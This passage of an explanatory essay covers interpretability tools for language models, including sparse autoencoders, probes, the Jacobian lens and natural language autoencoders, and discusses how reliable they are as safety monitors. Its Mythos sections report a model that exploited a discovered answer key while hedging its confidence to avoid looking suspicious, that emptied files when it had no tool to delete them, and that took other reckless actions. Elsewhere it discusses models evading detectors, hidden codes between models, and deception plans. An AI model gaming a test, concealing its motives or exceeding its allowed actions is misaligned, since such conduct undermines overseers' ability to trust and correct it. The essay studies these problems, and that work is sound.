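f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

Nearly all of these numbers are zero on any one token. The decoder, W₂, multiplies each of the others by that feature's direction and adds up the results to get a reconstruction, ĥ:

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

Training adjusts both matrices to make this loss small:

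‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the squared length of the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty for using features, and λ sets its weight. When λ is small, the SAE reconstructs the activations well but uses many features at once, which makes the result hard to read. Increasing λ reduces the number of active features but makes the reconstruction worse. Because researchers choose λ, an SAE doesn't reveal a natural number of active concepts.

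A reconstruction error doesn't always mean that a concept is missing from the SAE's list. Take the earlier example that packed French text, dogs and law into two numbers, and suppose an SAE has learned exactly the right three directions and uses them in both its encoder and decoder matrices. French text gives the activations (1, 0), which the encoder turns into 1, 0, 0 and the decoder turns back into (1, 0). French text about dogs gives (1/2, √3/2). The encoder turns this into 1/2, 1/2, 0, which correctly identifies the two concepts, but the decoder returns (1/4, √3/4), which is only half as long as it should be.

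The penalty for using features also causes errors. If the SAE gives French a strength of a instead of 1, its loss on French text is (1 − a)² + λa. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.1 at full strength but 0.0975 at a strength of 0.95, so training pushes the SAE to understate the strength. Many newer SAEs avoid most of this by penalising the number of active features instead of their strengths, but they may then omit faint concepts. Including a concept of strength 0.2 lowers the squared error by only 0.04, so if each active feature adds 0.05 to the loss, the loss is lower without it.

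The SAE learns its features without labels. After training, researchers read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and label it, or have a language model do this.

### What "90% explained" means

Researchers usually measure the leftover as the fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU:

FVU = average of ‖h − ĥ‖² / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the layer's average activation vector. An SAE that returned h̄ for every input would have an FVU of 1, so reproducing only what all inputs have in common doesn't count as explaining any of the variance. The vector h − h̄ is called the centred activation.

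Because the formula uses squares, the error can be fairly large even when the FVU is small. If an SAE explains 90% of the variance, the FVU is 0.1, and the error is typically about 0.32 (√0.1) times as long as the centred activation.

| Variance explained | FVU | Length of error relative to centred activation |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.10 |

To halve the length of the error, researchers have to cut the FVU to a quarter of its value. Neither the FVU nor the error's length measures the share of concepts that the SAE misses, or the share of inputs on which its features are wrong.

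### From 512 neurons to GPT-4

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer language model whose MLP had 512 neurons. The SAEs learned between 512 and 131,072 features, and the team closely studied one set of 4,096. They preferred SAEs partly because the method is fairly weak, and a stronger one might recover information from the activations that the model can't access.

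"Towards Monosemanticity" measured how much the 4,096 features had lost by running the model with the reconstructions in place of the MLP's real activations. The model kept about 79% of the improvement that the MLP normally makes to its predictions.

In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained three SAEs on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Each explained at least 65% of the variance in the layer's activations, with fewer than 300 features active on an average token. At 65%, the error vector is typically more than half as long as the activation vector measured from its mean. The same year, OpenAI researchers trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4. When they replaced the real activations with the SAE's reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's training compute.

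These three measures can't be compared directly. The first makes reconstructions look best, because deleting a layer can do so much damage that even a mediocre reconstruction scores well by comparison. Suppose a model's loss is normally 2, but 12 with a layer deleted and 3 with that layer's reconstruction in its place. The reconstruction recovers 90% of the difference, yet the rise in loss from 2 to 3 means that the model typically gives the right token a probability about 2.7 times lower.

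*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) is a more recent collection of SAEs, trained at three places in every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, which have between 270 million and 27 billion weights. The standard lists have about 16,000 or 256,000 features, and the longest, available for four layers of each model, have a million. These are much shorter than Anthropic's longest list for Claude 3 Sonnet, but they let outside researchers look at every layer of a model instead of just one. Google DeepMind (2025) hopes people will use the tools to audit AI agents and investigate unexpected behaviour.

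### Why the errors matter more than their size suggests

An SAE's loss weights errors in all directions of the activations equally, but some directions affect the model's output more than others. A small error in a direction that later layers depend on can change the answer, while an error in a direction they don't use does no harm. Two SAEs that explain the same share of the variance can therefore damage the model's predictions by very different amounts. McDougall and colleagues partly address this by giving some of their SAEs a second round of training that also penalises changes to the model's predictions.

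In 2024, Wes Gurnee tested whether SAE errors are worse than other errors of the same size. He replaced activations in GPT-2 Small with their SAE reconstructions and measured how much the model's next-token predictions changed. For comparison, he replaced the same activations with random points equally far from the originals. The reconstructions changed the predictions roughly 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, which suggested that the SAEs were systematically losing information the model needed.

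The result depends on how the random errors are chosen. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) cites two follow-up studies in which the gap disappeared when the random errors pointed along the difference between two real activation vectors.

A likely explanation is that a completely random direction mostly misses the directions the network uses, whereas the difference between two real activation vectors is made up of them. If so, SAE errors do about as much damage as other changes in the directions the network uses, and the leftover isn't just harmless noise.

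### What is in the leftover?

Engels and colleagues studied the errors of SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models with 2 billion to 9 billion weights. They recorded each SAE's error on about 247,000 activation vectors from ordinary text. They used 150,000 of the vectors to find the matrix that best predicted the error from the activations, then tested it on the rest. It predicted about half of the error on average, ranging from 15% to 72% across SAEs.

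We would expect this if the SAEs had failed to learn some directions. In an earlier example, the activations were (10, 1), where the second number was 1 if the model was lying, and the reconstruction was (10, 0), so the error was (0, 1). A matrix that sets the first number to 0 and keeps the second would predict such errors perfectly. But researchers couldn't tell from the matrix that the second number had anything to do with lying, so they can predict an error without being able to interpret it.

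Longer lists had less of this predictable error, presumably because they included some of the missing directions. The other half, the unpredictable error, is more of a problem for people who hope to eliminate what's left over with bigger SAEs. In the middle layers that Engels and colleagues studied most closely, it stayed about the same size as the lists grew, provided the number of features active at once didn't change. In some other layers it shrank slightly. OpenAI researchers had found something similar in GPT-4, where the total error fell towards a floor above zero as they added features.

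Engels and colleagues suspect that the unpredictable error contains fewer undiscovered features. They tested this by training a separate SAE on each kind of error. The SAE trained on the unpredictable error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the other, and its features were slightly harder to interpret. These differences are in the expected direction but small, so they are only weak evidence that the two kinds of error are fundamentally different. Both kinds harmed the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size.

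They also compared the errors of SAEs of different sizes on each token. Larger SAEs had smaller errors overall, but their errors were usually still relatively large on the tokens where a small SAE's were. Multiplying the small SAE's squared error by a constant predicted the larger one's fairly well. Checking one SAE with a second, larger one therefore gives less protection than using two methods whose mistakes are unrelated.

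Engels and colleagues tried two ways to shrink the leftover, with limited success. In one, they kept the SAE's list of features but searched more slowly and carefully for the ones to use on each token. This reduced the total FVU by 3% to 5% but hardly changed the unpredictable part. In the other, they used the outputs of SAEs at earlier points in the network, which predicted at most about 10% of the total error.

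### Do the features mean what their labels say?

Even a perfect reconstruction would help people understand a network only if they could tell what the features meant. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggest typing any sentence into Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features. The features that activate often don't fit a crisp explanation. A feature can have a clear meaning when strongly active and no obvious one when weakly active, so a label based on the strongest examples may describe only some of what the feature responds to.

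A feature can also fail to respond when it should. *A is for Absorption* describes features that seem to track a concept but don't respond to apparently arbitrary examples of it, because a more specific feature responds instead. Training encourages this because it penalizes the SAE for using more features. For example, an SAE with one feature for animals and another for dogs could activate both on the word "dog". If it added the animal direction to the dog feature, it could get the same reconstruction with only that feature active, and the penalty would be smaller. The "animal" feature would then respond to cats and horses but not to dogs.

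The study found this problem, which it calls feature absorption, in every language-model SAE it tested, including hundreds that other researchers had published. The problem matters a lot for safety because the misses aren't random, so using a "deception" feature to monitor more conversations might not catch what it missed. Someone who knew about the more specific feature could monitor both, but would first have to find it among thousands or millions of features.

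The list of features also depends on the SAE's size and random starting values, not just on the model. Engels and colleagues cite a finding that larger SAEs learn some new features and also split existing ones into narrower versions, so a small SAE might have one feature for dogs where a larger one has several. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that SAEs trained on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, but with different random starting values, shared only about 30% of their features. Two different lists can both be useful, but it is hard to believe that either is the definitive list of the model's concepts.

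### Features from a network that has learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested SAEs on networks that had learned nothing. They replaced the trained weights of the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 7 billion weights, with random numbers with the same average and spread. They then trained SAEs on the activations of both versions and had a language model describe a sample of the features.

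They scored each description by showing a language model passages with some tokens marked and asking it to use the description to judge which passages had the right tokens marked. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The SAEs often had similar reconstruction errors too. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower, which agrees with what Bricken and colleagues found in their one-layer model.

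Features found in a random network can reflect the real text it receives, so people aren't necessarily imagining their meaning. If the network gets the same vector each time the word "river" appears, its later activations will carry some trace of "river", and an SAE can find it. When Heap and colleagues replaced a token's vector with new random noise every time the token appeared, so that no trace could survive, the descriptions of the features scored close to chance.

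The features also differed in a way the scores didn't measure. Each feature in the random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens, while features in the trained networks responded to a wider variety of tokens in later layers, as we'd expect if they tracked more abstract concepts. One participant in the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* noted that the sampled features from the random network all tracked single tokens. The participant called the result valid but thought the automatic labelling method partly explained it.

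So the study shows that a good average score for the labels is poor evidence that an SAE has found anything the network *learned*. For example, a feature for the word "river" can have an excellent label even though we can learn almost nothing from it about how the model works. The study doesn't show that features from trained networks are imaginary.

### Google DeepMind's comparison with simple probes

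In 2025, Smith and colleagues, who had worked extensively on SAEs, reported a test of whether the features were useful for a practical task. The task was detecting harmful requests, including those disguised with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They expected SAEs to have an advantage on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe that reads only a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up irrelevant patterns than one that reads every activation.

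They trained both kinds of probe on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks that weren't in the training data. Given a random harmful prompt and a random harmless one from this test set, the ordinary linear probe scored the harmful one higher about 99.9% of the time. Probes that used a single feature were much worse. Probes that used about 20 features did well on prompts like those in the training data but clearly worse on the test set from other sources, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

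In another experiment, the researchers trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the real activations. This made almost no difference on familiar prompts, but on unfamiliar ones the probe's score fell by about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The leftover therefore contained information about harmful intent, and testing only on familiar prompts would hardly have revealed the loss.

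The SAEs did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the training data. A feature for question marks separated the harmful prompts from the harmless ones very well, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed this and other accidental differences, which probably made the linear probe more reliable too. Wang and colleagues, whose probes flagged requests about baking bread, had a similar problem with their training data. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that simple methods without SAEs can find such flaws about as well, and that adding SAEs to other probing methods brought no consistent improvement.

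After these results, Smith and colleagues made research on improving SAEs a lower priority. They don't consider SAEs useless, but think the field had probably invested too much in them, partly because the main measure of progress may have been misleading. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* similarly warns that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to whether an SAE is useful for the tasks people care about.

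Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that even an SAE that split the activations perfectly into human concepts might not produce better probes. He argued that the comparison mainly tested whether classifiers work better on unfamiliar data when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, which might be false even if the concepts are real. A member of the DeepMind team answered that a large gap still counts against SAEs, because it suggests they failed to find the right concepts for an important task.

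Marks seems right that the probes with few features are weak evidence about whether SAEs break activations down correctly. "Harmful intent" may be a mixture of many concepts, in which case a probe limited to 20 features would do badly however good the features were. But his objection doesn't apply to the probe trained on reconstructions, which could use every number in the reconstruction and still did worse. The SAE must therefore have lost something relevant or made it harder to read.

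Marks also thinks researchers should test SAEs on tasks where they have a realistic advantage. In one experiment, he and his colleagues worked with a classifier that guessed people's professions from short biographies but relied partly on gender. They picked out and removed the gender-related features without needing examples labelled by gender. He later acknowledged that deleting gendered words also worked well, which made the task less impressive.

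Peng, Movva and colleagues, in *Position*, offer a way to reconcile the good and bad results. They accept that SAEs may be worse than other methods for acting on concepts already chosen, but argue that SAEs are especially good at discovering concepts nobody had thought of. The question-mark feature fits this view quite well. If this view is right, SAEs would also be more useful for discovering unknown dangers than for checking whether a known one is present.

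### Features in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic used SAEs in this way while training Claude Mythos Preview. The researchers picked out features related to deception, cheating, distress and other concerns, and added others they noticed while reading transcripts. They regularly sampled transcripts from training and flagged any where one of these features was more active than in 99% of a comparison set. Claude helped sort the results into groups and discard uninteresting ones, such as fiction in which a character did something bad. People read the most worrying groups.

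In one flagged case, the model was supposed to delete some files, but because of a bug it had no tool for deleting them, so it emptied them. While it considered this, a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active. Emptying the files worked, but Anthropic worried that rewarding this could teach the model to ignore restrictions. Cases like this show that features can lead people to problems they might have missed. Anthropic chose these cases as examples, so they don't show how many problems the features failed to flag.

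Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems it found this way, but it never used the features directly as a training signal. That choice avoided the most obvious form of the danger in claim (d), that training against a detector teaches a model to evade it.

A developer might also hope to make a model safer by suppressing features related to risk. Anthropic's steering experiments suggest this could go wrong. As described earlier, weakening or strengthening the "unsafe and risky code" feature made an early version of Mythos Preview search less for login credentials. In some other situations, moderately strengthening such features made the model misbehave more, and only a stronger push led to refusals. Anthropic thinks a moderate push brings up the idea of the bad action, and a stronger push also brings up the idea that the action is bad.

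Suppression made the model behave better in the credential search, though people sometimes summarise these experiments as showing that the model became more aggressive when researchers suppressed its sense of risk. The closest result to that summary comes from another experiment, which used directions for emotions and personality traits instead of SAE features. Anthropic took transcripts in which the model had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files, cut them off just before that point and had the model continue.

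Pushing the activations towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and do more damage. Pushing them towards frustration, paranoia or perfectionism made it deliberate more often, and destructive actions were less common than when the researchers pushed the other way. So suppressing something like caution can make a model more reckless, but a developer couldn't have predicted these effects from the labels alone.

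A feature's effects also often changed during later training, so Anthropic found it hard to explain changes in behaviour by looking at which features had become more or less active. Experimental results from one version of a model may therefore not apply to the next. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its internals indicated it was aware the actions were transgressive.

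### How much opacity does the leftover prove?

Many people were excited about SAEs because they hoped for what Marks calls "enumerative safety", which depends on having a complete list of a model's concepts, as Elhage and colleagues had wanted. The activity that SAEs leave unexplained is strong evidence that current SAEs can't provide such a list. Marks thinks that people who were counting on enumerative safety should revise their views substantially.

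Much better reconstruction might not be enough either, because rare events barely affect an average. Suppose that on 1 token in 10,000, a network very strongly represents a plan to deceive its developers, with a vector as long as the typical centred activation. This adds only about 0.01% to the variance. An SAE that would otherwise have explained 90% of the variance could miss the plan completely and still explain 89.99%. Even an SAE that explains 99.9% could miss it, because a feature for something so rare would barely reduce the training loss.

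Researchers can get at some of the information that SAEs lose by other means. A simple probe detected harmful intent better from the full activations than from the reconstructions. A good reconstruction also doesn't show that researchers understand the network, since Heap and colleagues' SAEs reconstructed the activations of random networks fairly well, although those networks had learned nothing. If an SAE explains 90% of the variance, it is therefore a mistake for a critic of the phrase to call the model 90% transparent, or for a defender to call the other 10% inscrutable.

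Marks never expected a complete list. He doubts that exhaustive, highly accurate interpretability would be much more valuable than the vague kind, and thinks the vague kind should already be useful if interpretability is ever going to be. He attributes only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to finding problems nobody anticipated. Yudkowsky would probably give this more weight, since he expects some problems to appear only once systems are already dangerous.

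## Can a model's unspoken thoughts be translated into plain words?

An unspoken thought here is a concept that is active inside a model but missing from its text. A sparse autoencoder produces numbered features, and people still have to work out what each one means. Newer methods skip that step by producing words. The Jacobian lens lists single words that a model's activations make it more likely to output, and an activation verbalizer describes the activations in sentences. Astral Codex Ten, which explains both methods, writes that interpretability is "starting to feel exciting again" after the disappointment with sparse autoencoders.

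### How the Jacobian lens works

If researchers change the activations at one layer very slightly, they can calculate how the scores for upcoming words will change. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, built the lens from this calculation, mostly using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A Jacobian is a matrix of rates of change: the entry in row i and column j is how fast output number i rises as input number j rises. For each layer, the researchers computed

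J = average of ∂h′ / ∂h

where h is the vector for one token at that layer, and h′ is the vector at the last layer for the same token or a later one. They averaged over the tokens in each prompt and over 1,000 prompts, which resembled the model's training text. To read a vector h, they calculate

scores = W · norm(Jh)

Here W is the final matrix the model uses to score tokens, and norm is a rescaling step it already uses. The reading is the list of highest-scoring tokens.

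Multiplying W by J gives one direction for each token. Suppose a layer has only two numbers, the direction for "France" is (2, −1), and the direction for "bread" is (0, 3). Ignoring the rescaling, if the activations are (3, 1), "France" scores 3 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 5 and "bread" scores 3 × 0 + 1 × 3 = 3, so "France" ranks first.

The averaging matters because a single prompt can create a connection that doesn't hold elsewhere. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a British person talking about the Napoleonic Wars, where the idea of an enemy makes the word "France" more likely. Suppose the "enemy" direction raises the score for "France" by 5 in 10 of the 1,000 prompts and has no effect in the rest. Its average effect is only 0.05, compared with nearly 1 for a direction that raises the score by 1 in almost every prompt. Gurnee and colleagues found that even 10 prompts outperformed two older lenses,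 and that more prompts helped only modestly.

One of the older methods, the logit lens, applies the final matrix to earlier layers as if they all used the same format. It works fairly well in late layers but often gives meaningless fragments in earlier ones. The other, the tuned lens, uses a matrix trained to predict the model's final output, and it tends to give the answer without the intermediate steps. On a prompt where the model had to identify Mars to answer "red", the tuned lens gave "red" from about 38% of the way through the layers, while the Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red".

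### Do the words match what the model reports?

In one test, Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of something from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Just before the model answered "Soccer", that word was high on the lens's list. When they swapped how strongly the activations pointed along the directions for "Soccer" and "Rugby", leaving everything else unchanged, the model answered "Rugby". Across fourteen categories, swaps like this put the new word among the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time.

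This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers built the lens from effects on the model's output and so expected some match. A better test is whether the model can report a concept that it wasn't about to mention. The researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations and asked what it noticed. While it processed this message, they added the direction for a word such as "lightning" to its activations. The model named the implanted word a little over half the time. The word "lightning" didn't appear earlier in the reply, so the direction wasn't simply forcing the word out at the first opportunity.

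The lens can also pick up a task the model is doing silently. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while working out 3² − 2. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the readings went from "arithmetic" and "math" in earlier layers to "nine" and then "seven". In the last few layers, they switched to the rest of "crookedly", which the model was about to write.

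### Does an unspoken middle step appear?

Astral Codex Ten illustrates one test with a question about the currency of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower. To answer "the euro", the model needs to identify France, which is in neither the question nor the answer. If "France" appears on the lens, and replacing it with "China" changes the answer to the yuan, the model was probably using France as a middle step.

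Gurnee and colleagues give a similar example with the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared at middle layers, and when they swapped it for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the answer that matched the new concept in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Astral Codex Ten's statement that the model "will answer according to the incorrect concept" therefore describes only the successful trials.

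The "ant" direction may happen to contain some "6", so that the swap inserts the answer instead of changing a step toward it. To check, the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the middle concept took effect about 17% earlier, which suggests the model used the concept before it worked out the answer.

An arithmetic problem shows this more clearly. To solve (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the model has to get 21 and then 42 before reaching 49, and all three numbers appeared on the lens in that order. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced 42 with 63, the model became much more likely to answer 70, which is 63 + 7. When they replaced 21 with 63, it became much more likely to answer 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. The effect of 63 depended on which step it replaced, as expected if the later steps operate on that number. But swapping the original 4 or 17 had almost no effect, so the model apparently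 did the first addition in a way the lens doesn't capture.

The researchers also tried using the same swap for several questions. They replaced "France" with "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model gave China's. But across sixteen kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps worked, or 101 at double strength. At normal strength, 42 of the 48 country swaps worked, and none of the number-word swaps did. Swaps mostly failed where the original word was only weakly present. The model may handle small numbers in some other way, or it may represent them in directions that don't match the lens's.

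### What lies outside the lens's words?

Because a model has more tokens in its vocabulary than dimensions in a layer, the lens's directions could reproduce almost any vector if researchers combined enough of them. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few, usually up to 25. They call the set of vectors these combinations can produce the J-space. After subtracting what random directions would explain, they found that the J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations. As a description of everything in a layer, the lens is much worse than Anthropic's SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, which explained at least 65%.

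But this small part has a disproportionate effect on the answers to two-step questions. The researchers found a direction for each middle concept without using the lens, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. The inside part typically contained only 10% to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the outside part. The 28% fell to 6% when the researchers also stopped the outside part from affecting the J-space at later layers.

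Other tasks hardly depend on the J-space. In one experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" while it read the question that followed.

| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Name the currency used before the euro | peseta | franc |
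| Continue the passage | fluent Spanish | fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches languages | yes | yes |

In the last task, someone had inserted a French sentence into the passage, and the model still noticed it. The lens showed the word "Spanish" in every task, even those where changing it made no difference. Finding a word with the lens during a task therefore doesn't show that the model is using it for that task.

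Sometimes the model uses information that doesn't appear on the lens. When it continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, so it must have been tracking their length, but no numbers appeared. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared at twenty positions, and the model answered 46. Replacing the numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed this answer to 65 but had no effect on where the model broke lines.

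Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten strongest word directions at each token across many layers, except for words the model was about to write. Accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while scores on multiple-choice questions and on judging a text's sentiment barely changed. The researchers describe the processing that survives the removal as "automatic", but say they can't predict which tasks will need the J-space. They also don't claim that monitoring the J-space would be enough to catch a badly behaved model, because a habit strongly reinforced in training might bypass it.

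### Why a list of words isn't a thought

Even within the J-space, the lens can only show single tokens. A concept like "photosynthesis" is several tokens long, so it may appear only as "phot". The lens also doesn't show how the words relate to each other. If the top words are "user", "model" and "lie", a reader can't tell whether the user lied to the model, the model is about to lie to the user, or they are discussing a novel about lying. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the model may combine its concepts in ways that a list of words can't convey. They also found the lens's output mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers, and sometimes couldn't make sense of it in later ones.

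A variant called the "template lens" partly solves the problem of long words. The researchers had Claude write passages leading up to each of about 12,700 words, then averaged the model's activations at the end of those passages. With this lens, they could swap "Tchaikovsky" for "Beethoven" and change the composer's nationality from Russian to German. But it sometimes gives the answer too early, much as the tuned lens does, and someone must also choose the vocabulary in advance.

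Outsiders can try the Jacobian lens because Gurnee and colleagues released their code, and the website Neuronpedia offers readings from open models. *J-Space*, an explainer on Hugging Face, tries to reproduce a small example on one of these models. A small example helps check that the method works on models other than Claude, but it can't confirm the success rates Anthropic measured on its own models. Gurnee and colleagues call the J-space a global workspace, after a theory in neuroscience. Whether they have discovered something new is partly separate from whether the lens works.

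### Training a model to describe another model

An activation verbalizer can produce sentences rather than a list of words. In the older way of training one, researchers start with activations whose background they know, such as the text the model was reading or a hidden instruction it had received. They give these activations to a second language model, ask it about that background, and reward it for correct answers. They can then use the trained model on activations whose background they don't know.

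Astral Codex Ten warns that such a model may make "shameless guesses" when it doesn't have the answer. Training could encourage this. Suppose, as an invented example, that 80% of the French texts in the training set come with a request for translation. A verbalizer that can detect French but can't detect the request will be right about these texts 80% of the time if it always writes "The user wants this French text translated." The sentence will sound just as confident the other 20% of the time, and readers won't be able to tell from the wording that the verbalizer detected the French but guessed the request.

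Testing the verbalizer on new examples similar to its training data wouldn't necessarily expose the problem, since guessing would succeed there too. The verbalizer might do much worse on a kind of misbehaviour its trainers had never seen. They can't easily include real secret plans in the training set, because they would first need to know what the model was secretly planning.

### What did Mythos do with the answer key?

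Astral Codex Ten recounts a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview. During a test, the model accidentally found the answer key while exploring the computer it was running on. A verbalizer described the model as deciding to give the correct answer with low confidence, because high confidence would "look suspicious". It also described the model as excusing itself because the discovery "was unintentional". The model did give the correct answer with low confidence.

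This is impressive because the description came from activations, not from anything the model wrote, and it fits the model's behaviour. But the behaviour confirms only that the model stated low confidence, not why. The model might have hedged because it doubted the answer key. A verbalizer that picked up only "answer key", "test" and "low confidence" could have supplied the motive from the many stories about cheating students in its training data.

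Researchers could test for this motive by weakening the directions related to suspicion and seeing whether the model became more confident. They could also put the model in the same situation with no reason to hide anything. If the verbalizer still produced the explanation that high confidence would look suspicious, that explanation would probably be a guess. A single case consistent with the motive can't show which explanation is right, particularly when someone chose it because it is striking.

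### Checking a description by rebuilding the activations

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained verbalizers without known answers. Their method uses two language models:

activations → description → rebuilt activations

The activation verbalizer writes the description, and the activation reconstructor then has to recover the original activations from that text alone. According to Anthropic, the researchers ran a large amount of text through the model under study, collected its activations, and trained the pair to make the rebuilt activations as similar as possible to the originals. The descriptions weren't insightful at first but became more informative as the reconstructions improved. Neuronpedia (2026) says that earlier verbalizers weren't paired with a reconstructor, and it lets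 outsiders use the new ones.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is similar in purpose to an SAE, but it compresses activations into text instead of a list of feature strengths. A reconstructor then tries to rebuild the activations from the text, which gives researchers a check that they don't get from a verbalizer alone. If the text leaves out something that greatly affects the activations, the reconstruction will usually be poor.

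The check doesn't guarantee that a description is true, though. In the earlier example, the activations were (10, 1), where the 10 tracks the topic, such as cooking, and the 1 means that the model is lying. The description "This is about cooking" might produce (10, 0), which is a close match but leaves out that the model is lying. The verbalizer could also add "and the user is a retired chef" without affecting the score, if people's jobs didn't affect the reconstructor's output. Worse, training could produce a private code between the two models in which "retired chef" means that the model is lying. The reconstructor would then return exactly (10, 1), but anyone reading the description would be misinformed about the user's job and wouldn't learn that the model is lying.

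Both halves are language models, so ordinary English is probably easier for them to use than a code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues are rightly cautious in calling the results "plausible interpretations" of the model's internals. Researchers could check for a code by rewording each description before passing it to the reconstructor. "A former professional cook" should work about as well as "a retired chef" if the words have their usual meaning. They could also delete one claim at a time and see whether the reconstruction gets worse, though deleting a false claim could also make it worse if that claim had become part of the code.

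Gurnee and colleagues raise the same worry about training the two models together, and they tried a stricter design, the oracle lens. They trained the reconstructor first and then froze it, so that it couldn't adapt to the verbalizer's inventions. They also required it to rebuild the activations as a sum of directions, one for each short phrase. For a user who had taken 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, one phrase was "this dosage be toxic". The oracle lens explained 31% of the variance after a rescaling step, considerably less than NLAs do. The researchers suspect from the design that it invents less, but they haven't measured how often it does so.

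### How accurate are the descriptions?

Dubach reports in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* that an NLA described the model as recognising an evaluation on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming tasks. The figure was under 1% on real conversations from users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on them. So the descriptions respond to some real difference between the two sets. But neither figure is an error rate, because nobody knows how many of the problems the model really recognised as tests. It would help to know how often a language model would call the problems tests if it read only the problems and not the activations. If it did so for about 26% of them, the NLA might be describing the prompt.

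Agreement from a different method provides some reassurance. Gurnee and colleagues built a simple score from the Jacobian lens's readings for "fictional" and "simulation", and tested it on nearly 800 positions in safety-test transcripts. About 85% of the time, a random position where an NLA had found signs of evaluation awareness scored higher than a random position where it hadn't. The two methods work differently, so they are unlikely to share every mistake. But both could be detecting an artificial-looking scenario, whether or not the model had concluded that it was being tested.

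A larger comparison shows how hard it is to find a reference answer. Gurnee and colleagues had an AI investigator assess eighteen claims about a model's internal processing in six transcripts, using either NLA descriptions or the lens's word lists. The investigator scored about the same with either tool on four transcripts. On the other two, it scored 10.0 and 9.9 out of 10 with the NLA, and 4.5 and 6.0 with the lens. But the reference answers came from earlier work with NLAs, so the near-perfect scores don't show that the NLA was right.

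In one of these transcripts, a user wrote in English about drinking vodka at 3 a.m., and the model answered in Russian. The reference answer, based on the NLA, was that the model had represented the user as Russian from the start, even before the word "vodka". The lens gave no Russian-specific words at those early positions. The NLA may have detected something that has no single-word name, or it may have produced a false detail. The benchmark counts the lens as wrong, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the NLA used for the reference answers may be unreliable.

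Unfamiliar situations are even harder. As with an SAE, a concept that almost never appears in the training text has little effect on an NLA's average score, so the pair may never have learned to describe it.

### Does this make the matrices readable?

When researchers changed a thought they had read inside a language model from "spider" to "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that we have no idea what happens inside these models. Because the researchers correctly predicted the effect of the change, the experiment is better evidence of understanding than a fluent description would be. But similar swaps often failed in the wider test, even on questions the researchers had chosen because they knew the middle step.

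People who use a verbalizer to read one network are relying on another network that they don't understand either. Like a smoke alarm, it could still be useful if people had tested it on the kind of danger they wanted it to detect. Astral Codex Ten adds that the easiest verbalizer to train is a copy of the model under study, which is an awkward choice if that model might be plotting against its developers. A different model might be less likely to join the plot, but it could also be worse at reading the activations.

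The Jacobian lens avoids this problem because it is a fixed matrix that researchers calculate from the model itself. But they can use it to discover that the model got from webs to 8 by way of "spider" and still not know which weights identified the spider, or how later layers found the number of legs. An accurate verbalizer would leave a similar gap. It might correctly describe the model as hiding an answer key because confidence would look suspicious, without showing what produced that decision or what would have prevented it. Astral Codex Ten calls the current tools "enough to help around the edges, but not a solution anyone should rely on". Explaining how a model computes its answers requires tracing the connections between concepts as well as naming them.

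## Can anyone explain how a model works out an answer?

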